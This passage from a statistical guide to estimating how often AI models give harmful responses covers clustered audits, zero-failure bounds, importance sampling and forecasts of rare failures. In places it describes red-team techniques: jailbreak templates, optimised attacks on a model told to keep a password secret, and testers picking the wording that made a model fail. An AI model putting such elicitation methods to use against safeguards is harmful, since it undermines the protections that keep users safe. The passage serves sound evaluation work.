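Drawing whole users or conversations reduces the effective sample size when the turns within each are similar. Fifty conversations of 20 turns each, with a correlation of 0.1 between turns in the same conversation, give about the same precision as 345 turns drawn at random. If an evaluator instead draws 1,000 individual turns at random, the usual variance formula holds for any population, including one in which each user's turns are much alike.

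### Unequal weights

Weights reduce the effective size because a heavily weighted audit passes on more of its own randomness to the estimate. If the outcomes are independent and all have variance $\sigma^2$, a weighted average has variance $\sigma^2\sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2$. Dividing this by $\sigma^2/n$ gives Kish's formula:

$$\text{design effect}=\frac{n\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}.$$

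In the red team's audits, each of the 200 ordinary turns has a weight of 4.5, each of the 300 advice turns has a weight of 0.3, and each of the 500 security turns has a weight of 0.02. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 4,077, so the design effect is 4.08 and the effective sample size is 245.

That is smaller than the 350 calculated from the standard error, which corresponds to a design effect of 2.9. The two differ because Kish's formula assumes that outcomes vary equally in every cell. Ordinary audits contribute 4.05 of the 4.08 design effect from Kish's formula, but ordinary turns fail only 0.5% of the time, so their variance is 69% of the variance across all traffic. Multiplying 4.05 by 0.69 gives 2.78, and the other two cells bring the total to 2.86.

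Kalton and colleagues consider the formula adequate for most household survey planning, where many proportions lie between 20% and 80%, which keeps their variance $p(1-p)$ between 0.16 and 0.25. But the variance differs by a factor of 18 between ordinary and security turns.

Kish's formula never gives a design effect below 1, even when oversampling improves the estimate. It still gives 4.08 in the earlier variant of the example where security turns account for most of the failures, because the weights are the same. The actual design effect in that variant is 0.21, so the 1,000 audits give an estimate as precise as about 4,650 random ones would.

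The figure of 2.9 also has a weakness, because it relies on a failure rate estimated from one ordinary failure. The same calculation would give 3.5 with two ordinary failures and 0.2 with none. Kish's formula uses only the weights, so an evaluator can compute its result before the audit, and chance failures don't change it.

### Multiplying the two effects

Kish approximated the total design effect by multiplying the weighting effect by the clustering effect. In the example, $4.08\times1.9$ is about 7.75, so the 1,000 audits give about as much precision as a simple random sample of 129.

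Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, derive the product of the weighting and clustering design effects from a model. In this model, every outcome has the same variance, any two outcomes in the same cluster have the same correlation whatever their weights, and outcomes in different clusters are uncorrelated. The product is then exact if all clusters are the same size and all audits within a cluster have the same weight. If clusters are the same size but weights vary within them, the product overstates the loss of precision.

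In the example, the product is exact under the model if each prompt family contains only one kind of turn. If each family instead contained two ordinary prompts, three advice prompts and five security prompts, few pairs within a family would combine two heavy weights, so the design effect would be 4.7 and the effective size 214.

The assumption of equal variances fails here, as it did for weighting alone. If the correlation is 0.1 in every cell, using the cells' own variances gives a design effect of $2.86\times1.9=5.4$, or about 184 effective audits. The estimate of 0.73% then has a standard error of 0.63 percentage points.

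### Standard errors and bootstraps that keep clusters whole

An evaluator who has the audit results can estimate the standard error without assuming a value for $\rho$. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends cluster-robust standard errors, which add the products of deviations within each cluster to the usual variance:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2_{\text{clustered}}=\mathrm{SE}^2_{\text{usual}}+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(y_{ic}-\bar y)(y_{jc}-\bar y),$$

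where $y_{ic}$ is the outcome of audit $i$ in cluster $c$. If failures tend to occur together, these products are positive on average and the standard error grows. Apart from a negligible correction, the calculation adds up the deviations within each cluster, squares each total and sums the squares. For the post-stratified estimate, with weights that average 1, the same idea gives

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\left(\sum_{i\in c}w_i\,(y_i-\hat p_{h(i)})\right)^2,$$

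where $\hat p_{h(i)}$ is the failure rate in the audit's cell.

A cluster bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by simulation. The evaluator draws whole prompt families at random with replacement, keeps every audit in each family drawn, and recalculates the weighted estimate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In the example, if each family contains only one of the three kinds of turn, the evaluator would draw families separately within each kind. Drawing single audits instead of whole families would hide the correlation within families.

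Both methods need enough clusters. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated a classifier that was right 90% of the time on texts by 2,000 people, with a correlation of about 0.1 between texts by the same person. When samples had about 30 texts per person, 95% intervals from the cluster bootstrap contained the true value less than 90% of the time with fewer than 20 people. Their coverage stayed below 95% even with 50 people.

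Two remedies worked better. The first multiplies the effective sample size by $(1.96/t)^2$, where $t$ is the corresponding value from Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of clusters. This lowers the effective size by about 12% with 20 clusters and halves it with five. The second adds an invented person with one success and one failure to the data, then uses a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples people and then resamples texts within each person. With 20 people, both remedies had coverage of 94.7%, compared with 91.7% for a cluster bootstrap with the same addition. The hierarchical bootstrap's intervals were too wide when there were only about three texts per person.

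Anglin used the adjusted effective size in approximate intervals for a proportion. Kaur warns against using it in the exact binomial interval, which requires a whole number of independent trials, and recommends modelling the correlation with a beta-binomial distribution instead. The choice of method matters most when failures are few. Clustering also makes an audit with no failures weaker evidence of a low rate.

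Neither estimation method can detect clustering from a single failure. Suppose the 200 ordinary audits in the example come from 20 families of ten and include one failure. The standard estimate of $\rho$ is then exactly zero, whatever the true correlation, and the cluster-robust standard error is about the same as the usual one. The cluster bootstrap omits the failing family in 36% of its repetitions, and an ordinary bootstrap omits the failing audit in 37%. An evaluator with only one failure has to take a plausible correlation from other audits and show how the interval changes with it.

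### Counting prompts or responses

Calculating an effective sample size also requires counting failures and trials in the same unit. Kaur illustrates this with the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 held-out prompts, or 1,640 in all, and reported that in four cases the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal.

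Anthropic flagged 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Dividing the four prompts by the 1,640 responses would give 0.24%, but that mixes two units. If Anthropic flagged a prompt whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, the four prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. The card doesn't report how many there were, although it mentions that about half of the sampled responses to one flagged prompt were affected.

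The rate per response is more relevant to claims about deployment, because users receive responses. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about leading models and found only one harm rate reported with an exact numerator and denominator. None of the disclosures gave the information about correlation needed to interpret such a rate.

### Design effects measured in model evaluations

Miller's comparison of clustered and usual standard errors for Anthropic models on three published tests shows how large the loss can be. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM contains 250 school mathematics problems, each translated into ten languages.

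Four evaluations from 2026 offer further measurements:

- Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, put 120 questions, such as who is the best estate agent in a given city, to four models with web search. Each model answered each question five times, and Żatuchin recorded whether the answer named a person.
- *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measures sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by giving the same 350 prompts to eight variants of Google's Gemini.
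- *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests advice on industrial maintenance, with about 45 questions generated from each rule.
- *GYROval* (2026) tests cultural values with 225 short scenarios, each run 30 times at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model's answers nearly identical.

Squaring Miller's ratios of standard errors gives the design effects in the first three rows below, and the clustering formula then gives approximate correlations.

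| Evaluation | Cluster | Answers per cluster | Correlation | Design effect | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H, Miller | Passage | 3 | 0.09 | 1.2 | about 2,900 of 3,498 |
| MGSM, Miller | Problem | 10 | 0.28 | 3.5 | about 710 of 2,500 |
| DROP, Miller | Passage | 16 | 0.54 | 9.3 | about 1,030 of 9,622 |
| *The Granularity Gap* | Prompt | 25 | 0.17 | 5.2 | 1,716 of 8,830 |
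| Żatuchin | Prompt | 20 | 0.26 | 5.9 | 407 of 2,400 |
| *GYROval* | Scenario | 30 | near 1 | about 30 | about 225 of 6,750 |
| *DiagnosticIQ* | Rule | 45 | 0.90 | about 40 | about 130 |

All but one of these correlations are above the 0.1 assumed in the running example. With Żatuchin's correlation, ten prompts per template would give a design effect of 3.3 instead of 1.9. But an evaluator shouldn't copy a design effect from another study, because design effects depend on the number of answers per cluster as well as the correlation. Even within Żatuchin's data, the design effect ranged from 2.3 for questions about Poland to 8.9 for questions about the Baltic countries.

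Correcting for clustering can change a conclusion. In nine pairs of translated questions, the models named a person in 36.7% of answers to the English version and 15.6% of answers to the local-language version. A test that treated all 360 answers as independent gave $p=0.000007$, and the corrected test gave $p=0.074$. The correction is also easy to omit. Żatuchin reports an overall naming rate of 25.8% with an interval from 24.1% to 27.6%, which is what 2,400 independent answers would give. With 407 independent answers, the interval would run from about 21.8% to 30.3%.

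This wider interval applies to all the questions of this kind that people might ask, not just to these 120. More answers to the same questions would hardly narrow it, since the effective sample size can't exceed $120/0.258$, or about 465.

Comparisons between models are an exception because all four models answered the same questions, so differences in how easily a question elicits a name largely cancel. Applying the design effect to such a comparison would make it look less certain than it is. *The Granularity Gap* acknowledges that its intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow, but the main differences it found between generations of Gemini remained significant in a prompt-by-prompt test.

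### Different thresholds, different effective sizes

The correlation $\rho$ depends on the outcome being counted, so one dataset can have several effective sample sizes. Suppose a judge scores the severity of each response from 0 to 10, and the evaluator reports the shares above 5 and above 9. Scores for responses from one template may nearly always fall on the same side of 5, while scores above 9 are scattered among many templates. The share above 5 then has the larger design effect.

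Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, proves a version of this for thresholds chosen from the sample itself, such as a cutoff that 95% of scores should fall below. A different sample would give a different cutoff, so the true share below it varies. For a target share $p$ and many independent clusters of size $m$, the variance of the true share is approximately

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left[1+(m-1)\rho_I(p)\right].$$

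Here $\rho_I(p)$ is the correlation between whether one member of a cluster falls below the population's cutoff and whether another does. The proof uses the fact that the sample cutoff is below a given value exactly when enough of the sampled scores are, and the variance of the number of scores below that value follows the clustering formula. For a threshold fixed in advance, the same bracketed expression is the ordinary design effect for a yes-or-no outcome.

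Noonan tested the formula on 14,041 sentences from 946 documents, scoring each sentence by how badly a language model had labelled the names in it. Drawing about 1,000 single sentences at random gave an effective size of about 1,000 at every threshold. The results below come from 4,000 repetitions of drawing whole documents until they contained about 1,000 sentences.

| Share of scores below the cutoff | Correlation within documents | Effective size |
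|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.135 | 217 |
| 80% | 0.083 | 326 |
| 90% | 0.037 | 485 |
| 95% | 0.027 | 621 |

The correlation between scores can't replace $\rho_I(p)$. Noonan constructs pairs in which both members have the same score half the time and mirror-image scores, such as 0.95 and 0.05, the other half. The scores have zero correlation, yet when one member is in the top tenth, the other has a 50% chance of being there. The design effect at that threshold is 1.44, but using the correlation between scores would give 1.

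The effective size rose with the threshold for the documents, but it need not do so in other samples. If a few jailbreak templates produced most of the worst responses, the most severe failures could be the most clustered. An evaluator should therefore calculate the correlation separately for each severity level, although there may be too few severe failures to estimate it well.

The relative error can also be larger for a rare outcome than for a common one, even when the effective sample size is larger. With 217 effective observations, a share of 50% has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, or 7% of the share. With 621, a share of 5% has a standard error of 0.9 points, or 17% of the share.

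## Behaviours too rare to appear in the sample

Suppose none of 1,000 audited turns contains working instructions for a weapon. The estimated rate is zero, yet a million turns could still contain thousands of such responses. An evaluator can use the clean audit alone to put an upper limit on the rate, but estimating the rate itself requires knowing more about each prompt than whether a single response to it was harmful.

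### An upper bound from no failures

If each audited turn fails independently with probability $p$, the chance that none of $n$ turns fails is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because $\log(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $-\log 0.05$ is 2.996. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, which Kaur credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 1,000 clean audits the bound is 0.3%, or about 3,000 failures in a million turns. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean audits.

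Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use the two-sided version, which leaves 2.5% in each tail and raises the upper bound for 1,000 audits to 0.37%. The lower bound is zero whenever the sample contains no failures. For a single prompt, they raise it using the known probability that a language model assigns to each possible response. If a search finds harmful responses, the chance of harm is at least the sum of their probabilities, even if the search was biased. This lower bound needs no confidence level, but it relies on the harm classifier being right and does not limit how much higher the true chance might be.

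The rule of three also assumes that the audits are independent. The red team's 1,000 audits are equivalent to about 129 independent ones after the previous section's adjustments for unequal weights and families of similar prompts. Dividing 3 by 129 gives an upper bound of 2.3%, or 23,000 failures in a million turns.

That figure is only a rough guide, because an effective sample size describes the variance of an estimate and not the chance of seeing no failures. The chance can be calculated directly. With a correlation of 0.1, the beta-binomial model gives a family of ten prompts a chance of

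$$\prod_{j=0}^{9}\left(1-\frac{9p}{9+j}\right)\approx e^{-7.0\,p}$$

of containing no failures, the same as seven independent audits. The highest overall rate that fits a clean audit puts all the harm among ordinary turns, which had the fewest audits for their number. Their 200 audits, in 20 families of ten, count as about 140. The bound for ordinary turns is then 2.1%, and since they make up 90% of traffic, the overall bound is 1.9%. Both this figure and the 2.3% assume that the audited turns are typical of their kind.

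### How far a clean result can shift belief

In July 2026 Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, calculated how much a clean result should change an evaluator's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses, a higher failure rate $p_u$ and a lower one $r\,p_u$. If $n$ prompts produce no failures, the evaluator multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by the likelihood ratio

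$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-r\,p_u}\right)^{n}\approx e^{-n p_u(1-r)} .$$

The AdvBench test set has 520 prompts. A run with no harmful responses is 0.77 times as likely if the true rate of harmful behaviour is 0.1% as it is if the rate is 0.05%. After such a run, an evaluator who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would still put the chance of the higher one at about 43.5%.

One failure among the $n$ prompts gives a ratio of about $\Lambda_0/r$. The table shows Kaur's results for 520 prompts when the lower rate is half the higher one. One bit of evidence doubles or halves the odds.

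| Higher rate | Lower rate | Evidence from no failures | Evidence from one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 3.78 bits for the lower rate | 2.77 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 1.88 bits for the lower rate | 0.88 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.38 bits for the lower rate | 0.63 bits for the higher rate |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.04 bits for the lower rate | 0.96 bits for the higher rate |
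| 0.001% | 0.0005% | 0.004 bits for the lower rate | 1.00 bits for the higher rate |

A clean result and a single failure carry equal evidence when $n p_u(1-r)=\tfrac12\log(1/r)$. Solving for $p_u$ gives what Kaur calls the crossing rate,

$$p^{\times}\approx\frac{\log(1/r)}{2n(1-r)},$$

which is 0.13% for 520 prompts. Kaur emphasises that above this rate a clean result is stronger evidence than a failure. But above twice the crossing rate even a single failure favours the lower hypothesis, because the higher one would usually have produced more. The first two rows therefore compare two reassuring results.

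Kaur defines an evaluation's evidential ceiling as the largest shift in belief that one result could produce within a feasible budget. For reassurance, the ceiling is the shift produced by a clean run on as many prompts as the budget allows. When two candidate rates of harmful behaviour are compared, cutting the odds of the higher rate to a tenth of their earlier value takes 458 clean prompts if that rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1% and 460,514 if it is 0.001%. A clean run of at most 100,000 prompts can't halve the odds if the higher rate is below about one in 72,000.

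The required shift depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts from even odds that a model is unsafe, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, should want those odds cut to a hundredth. That takes 915 clean prompts at a rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

All these figures assume roughly independent prompts. When prompts resemble each other, a clean run becomes more likely under both hypotheses and distinguishes less well between them. The choice of a halved rate for comparison makes only a modest difference. Even when the alternative is a model that never fails, 520 clean prompts would multiply the odds of a 0.1% rate by only 0.59.

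A skilled attack can be far more informative than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur describes a hypothetical attack campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, that one result provides 3.17 bits of evidence, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts when the higher rate is 0.1%. If the success rates were 90% and 85%, a failure would provide only 0.58 bits. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often the attack works on both kinds of model, but laboratories almost never report even its success rate against unsafe models. The result is also evidence about whether attackers can make the model fail, rather than how often it fails in a month of ordinary use.

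### Repeated sampling and importance sampling

A prompt that produced one harmless response may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one if it is run again. This chance is the prompt's elicitation probability. Angell, Singhal and colleagues measured it in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using 313 plainly harmful requests without jailbreaks. For each request, they recorded each model's most predictable response, then drew 10,000 random ones.

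| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one predictable answer | Requests with at least one in 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automatic judge graded the responses. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response for 63% of requests, even if the model never failed. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge makes such mistakes less often than that, at least on Olmo's responses.

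Drawing 10,000 responses to every prompt is expensive. Importance sampling instead draws responses from a version of the model that is more likely to fail, then corrects for the change. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the original model gives response $x$ to the prompt, $Q(x)$ the probability under the altered version, and $h(x)$ equal 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. From $k$ responses drawn from $Q$, the estimated elicitation probability is

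$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

The ratio $P/Q$ is the weight. A response that the altered model gives 1,000 times as often as the original counts as a thousandth of a failure. As with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, the sampling probabilities cancel on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p]=\sum_x Q(x)\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}h(x)=\sum_x P(x)h(x)=p .$$

This requires $Q(x)$ to be above zero for every harmful response that the original model could give. The variance is

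$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac1k\left[\sum_x\frac{P(x)^2}{Q(x)}\,h(x)-p^2\right],$$

which becomes very large if the altered model seldom gives some harmful response that the original gives more often.

Suppose a prompt has a one in 10,000 chance of eliciting a harmful response. A sample of 500 responses from the original model would contain no failures 95% of the time. If the altered model makes every harmful response 5,000 times as likely, so that it fails half the time, 500 responses from it would contain about 250 failures, each with a weight of 0.0002. The standard error would then be about 4% of the true probability. Matching that precision with the original model would take five million responses.

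Now suppose the prompt has two kinds of harmful response, each with a probability of one in 20,000. The altered model gives one kind half the time but the other only once in 100,000 responses. In 99.5% of samples of 500, the second kind never appears and the estimate is about half the true value. When it appears, its weight is 5, so a single response raises the estimate to about 100 times the true value. The standard error is seven times the true value, which is larger than with ordinary sampling. A typical sample would not reveal this problem, because all of its weights would be small and similar.

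### How much importance sampling saves

Angell and colleagues compared importance sampling with brute-force estimates from 10,000 ordinary responses per prompt. They report that importance sampling achieved similar accuracy with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, for harmful requests, sycophancy and made-up facts. For example, 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000.

The comparison with brute-force sampling is least reliable for the rarest failures. If ten of 10,000 ordinary responses are harmful, the brute-force estimate is 0.1%, with a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. The researchers also left out prompts for which the brute-force sample found no harm, so the test can't show whether importance sampling is accurate for those prompts. The method also needs the exact probability of each response under both versions of the model, which outside evaluators can rarely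 get.

The saving also leaves out the work of finding a good sampling distribution. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared many ways of building one, using a billion labelled responses from a small model as a reference. No method both used little compute and came close to the model's real distribution of failures. The methods that used little compute stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs, and the method that eventually overtook them needed about a million. Sampling distributions closer to the real one gave more accurate importance-sampling estimates.

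All the methods did worse on two behaviours that the researchers tested in much longer responses, partly because small mismatches in the probability of each word accumulate over a response. An agent's run of many steps is therefore likely to be harder still.

### Weighted ensembles

Weighted ensemble sampling works without altering the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts it from physical simulation. The method starts many responses at once and gives each an equal share of a total weight of 1. At checkpoints, it pauses the half-written responses and groups those that seem similarly likely to end in harm. It then copies some responses and drops others so that each group has about the same number. The model then continues the resulting set of responses.

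Suppose that 98 of 100 half-written responses look ordinary and two look suspicious. Each of the 100 has a weight of 0.01. After resampling, 50 ordinary responses share a total weight of 0.98 and 50 copies of the suspicious ones share 0.02, so each suspicious copy has a weight of 0.0004. If five of those copies end in harm and no other response does, the estimated rate of harm is 0.2%. Ordinary sampling of 100 responses couldn't give an estimate between zero and 1%.

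Copying introduces no bias. Let group $b$ have total weight $W_b$ and receive $n_b$ copies. The method picks a response of weight $w_i$ for each copy with probability $w_i/W_b$, and each copy has weight $W_b/n_b$. The expected weight passed on is

$$n_b\cdot\frac{w_i}{W_b}\cdot\frac{W_b}{n_b}=w_i .$$

The estimate is unbiased even if the groups are chosen badly, but poor groups make it less precise. Liu, Didier and colleagues grouped responses by the model's internal activity early on, when the text contains few clues, and by a harm score later.

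They tested the method on a very small story-writing model, with a prompt that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 responses. With 14,336 samples per run, the best weighted ensemble's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.0020 percentage points across 40 runs, compared with 0.0037 for the importance-sampling method of Angell and colleagues. Ordinary sampling would have had about 0.0029. Ordinary sampling would therefore need 2.2 times as many samples to match the ensemble, but only about 0.6 times as many to match importance sampling. Grouping by harm score throughout also did worse than ordinary sampling.

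Liu, Didier and colleagues also compare how far each method's average estimate fell from a reference value. The errors were 1% to 4% for the best ensembles and 35% for importance sampling. This comparison is less informative because the reference came from about a million responses containing only 13 toxic stories, which gives it a standard error of about 28%.

On harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the ensemble again came closer to the reference than importance sampling did in all three categories reported. The table gives averages over five runs of 1,024 samples.

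| Category | Reference | Importance sampling | Weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

In the first two categories, though, failures are common enough that 1,024 ordinary samples would have given estimates at least as stable as the ensemble's.

Weighted ensembles have a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after sampling. In another story test, the researchers lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic and reused their existing samples. The lower threshold raised the reference probability from 0.0044% to 0.029%. The weighted ensembles tracked the new value, most of them to within about 2%, while the importance sampling estimate was 58% too low. The altered model used for importance sampling had concentrated on stories that met the original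 definition and rarely produced the milder ones that now counted.

### Forecasting from the largest observed risks

These methods estimate the risk of prompts that an evaluator already has. Jones and colleagues try to forecast the risk of prompts that users haven't sent yet by measuring the elicitation probability $p_i$ of each evaluation prompt and extrapolating from the largest values. These probabilities can be informative even when no sampled response was harmful.

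They convert each probability to a score, $\psi_i=-\log(-\log p_i)$, which spreads out very small values. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts with a score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, shows that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form, for which

$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

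at high scores, with $a$ negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. To forecast the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, they set $S=1/n$ and solve:

$$\psi(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}, \qquad p(n)=e^{-e^{-\psi(n)}} .$$

The formula implies that $-\log p(n)$ shrinks by a constant factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose that, on the fitted line, one evaluation prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-8}$ and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-6}$. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, so the forecast is $10^{-4.5}$ for one prompt in 10,000, about $10^{-3.4}$ for one in 100,000, and about $10^{-2.5}$, or 0.3%, for one in a million.

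Jones and colleagues tested this on requests, written by a language model, for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling. Using 100 to 1,000 evaluation prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for fitting a normal distribution to all the scores. About 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, so a minority must have been very far off. Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within one order of magnitude.

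Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that a whole deployment contains at least one failure. With 1,000 evaluation prompts and deployments of 10,000 to 500,000 prompts, their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method. Many of these probabilities were so small that even a large relative error would hardly affect a decision. In a smaller test closer to real use, they sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error for the worst prompt was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5.

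The largest deployments in these tests are far smaller than real ones. The forecasts also assume that evaluation prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution.

### Why forecasts err high or low

The forecasts for the worst prompt were too low only 34% of the time. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain this tendency to err high by splitting the error into parts:

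$$\text{forecast}-\text{actual}\approx T+C-G .$$

The rank term $T$ comes from not knowing how rare the highest evaluation scores are. With 1,000 prompts, the method assumes that one prompt in 1,001 would exceed the highest score. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the true figure is nearer one in 1,800. This makes scores seem to rise faster with rarity than they do, so the forecast is usually too high. The bias has the same form for every model.

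The curvature term $C$ depends on whether the tail is straight. If scores level off among rarer prompts, the forecast is too high, and if they rise faster, it is too low.

The occupancy term $G$ is never negative, so it can only lower the forecast. It appears when later use includes a rare kind of prompt that the evaluation set missed. Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case with a small model told to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A set of 44 evaluation prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contains at least one. A line fitted to an evaluation set without these attacks describes only the milder prompts.

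Forecasts can also be too low on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the chance that a response to WildChat prompts marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. Evaluators therefore can't treat the usual overestimate as a safety margin.

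One proposal is to train the model itself so that the forecast becomes accurate. In the password test, this cut the squared error of forecasts on new prompts by a factor of about 60. But an accurate forecast doesn't make a model safe. In a version without a safeguard against raising the model's risk, training reduced the squared error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest chance of leaking the password from about 11% to over 50%.

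### Rare responses and rare prompts

A harmful turn can be rare because the model seldom responds badly to a common prompt, or because users seldom send the prompt that makes it respond badly. The overall rate combines the two:

$$\theta=\sum_c D(c)\,p(c),$$

where $D(c)$ is the share of turns with prompt $c$ and $p(c)$ is that prompt's elicitation probability. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats work on fixed queries and work on the distribution of inputs as complementary for this reason.

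Suppose one model has a one in 10,000 chance of failing on any prompt, while another always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the rest. Each produces about 100 harmful turns in the invented month. An evaluator draws 1,000 prompts at random from the log and samples 10,000 responses to each. For the first model, the ten million responses contain about 1,000 failures, enough for a precise estimate. For the second, there is a 90% chance that the sample includes none of the dangerous prompts. All ten million responses would then be harmless, and the evaluator would wrongly estimate a failure rate of zero. Importance sampling of responses to the same prompts would give the same wrong estimate with less computing.

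The rule of three still holds for the second model because it doesn't depend on where the harm occurs. But the evaluator has only 1,000 independent prompts, so the upper bound stays at 0.3%.

Real models fall between these extremes. In the rewording test described earlier, Angell and colleagues estimated Phi-4's elicitation probability at five in a trillion for one question about belittling people and 0.15% for the worst of its rewordings. They also used prompts in one random part of this collection to predict the worst risk in the rest, with good results. But a random split leaves rewordings of nearly every question in both parts, so these results don't show what happens when an entire kind of prompt is missing from the sample.

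Extrapolation can help only if the sampled prompts come about as close to failure as the missing ones. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri suggest that the pattern Jones and colleagues found may mainly reflect how prompts in a dataset differ. Pernice and Aranguri's method extrapolates from versions of one small model that fail more often. It identified which prompts would ever produce a harmful response as well as ordinary sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer responses. It too has to start from a prompt or a procedure that generates prompts.

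Reweighting can't make up for a kind of prompt that is missing from the sample. The evaluator has to change which prompts enter the sample, for example by using a risk score to sample the log. Suppose the classifier described earlier, which flags 50,000 of the month's turns, flags all 100 dangerous ones. Auditing 261 flagged turns at random, as in that example, would raise the chance of catching at least one dangerous turn from about 10% to 41%. If the classifier flags none of the dangerous turns, the chance falls to about 7%.

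## Bias when the sampling or statistical model is wrong

Most of the estimates described so far depend on assumptions that the audits alone can't confirm. If an assumption is false, the estimate is biased, and the usual interval doesn't reflect this because it accounts only for sampling error. An evaluator can still calculate how much bias a given mistake would cause and how large a mistake would have to be to change a decision.

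### Selection on the outcome

Weighting each kind of turn by its share of traffic assumes that, within each kind, the red team's choice of turns was unrelated to whether the model failed. Red teams have good reasons to violate this assumption. For example, a tester may try five wordings and submit the one that made the model fail, so the choice depends on the outcome.

Suppose the true failure rates are again 0.5%, 2% and 10%, or 0.73% overall, but a harmful turn is $k$ times as likely to enter the sample as a harmless turn of the same kind. If the true rate in a cell is $p$, the expected failure rate among its audits is

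$$q=\frac{kp}{kp+1-p}.$$

With $k=2$, the audited failure rates are 1.0%, 3.9% and 18.2%. Weighting them by traffic gives 1.43%, almost double the true rate. The raw failure rate among the 1,000 audits would be 10.5%, so weighting removes most of the error, but it does not correct for selection within cells.

More audits don't reduce the bias. With ten times as many, divided in the same way, a typical 95% interval would run from about 1.0% to 1.8% and exclude the true rate.

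As with posterior predictive checks, the audits can't reveal the problem. One failure in 200 ordinary audits is equally consistent with a true rate of 0.5% under fair selection and a true rate of 0.25% when harmful turns are twice as likely to be picked. Kawano and colleagues cite a general result from 2008 that labelled data can't validate a model of how the labels were selected.

### Meng's identity

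Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact formula for the error of a sample average, however the sample arose. As before, let $y_i$ be 1 if turn $i$ is harmful and $S_i$ be 1 if it enters the sample, and let $f=n/N$ be the share of turns audited. Picture drawing one turn $I$ uniformly at random from the whole population. The sample average is then $\mathbb{E}[S_Iy_I]/\mathbb{E}[S_I]$, and its error is

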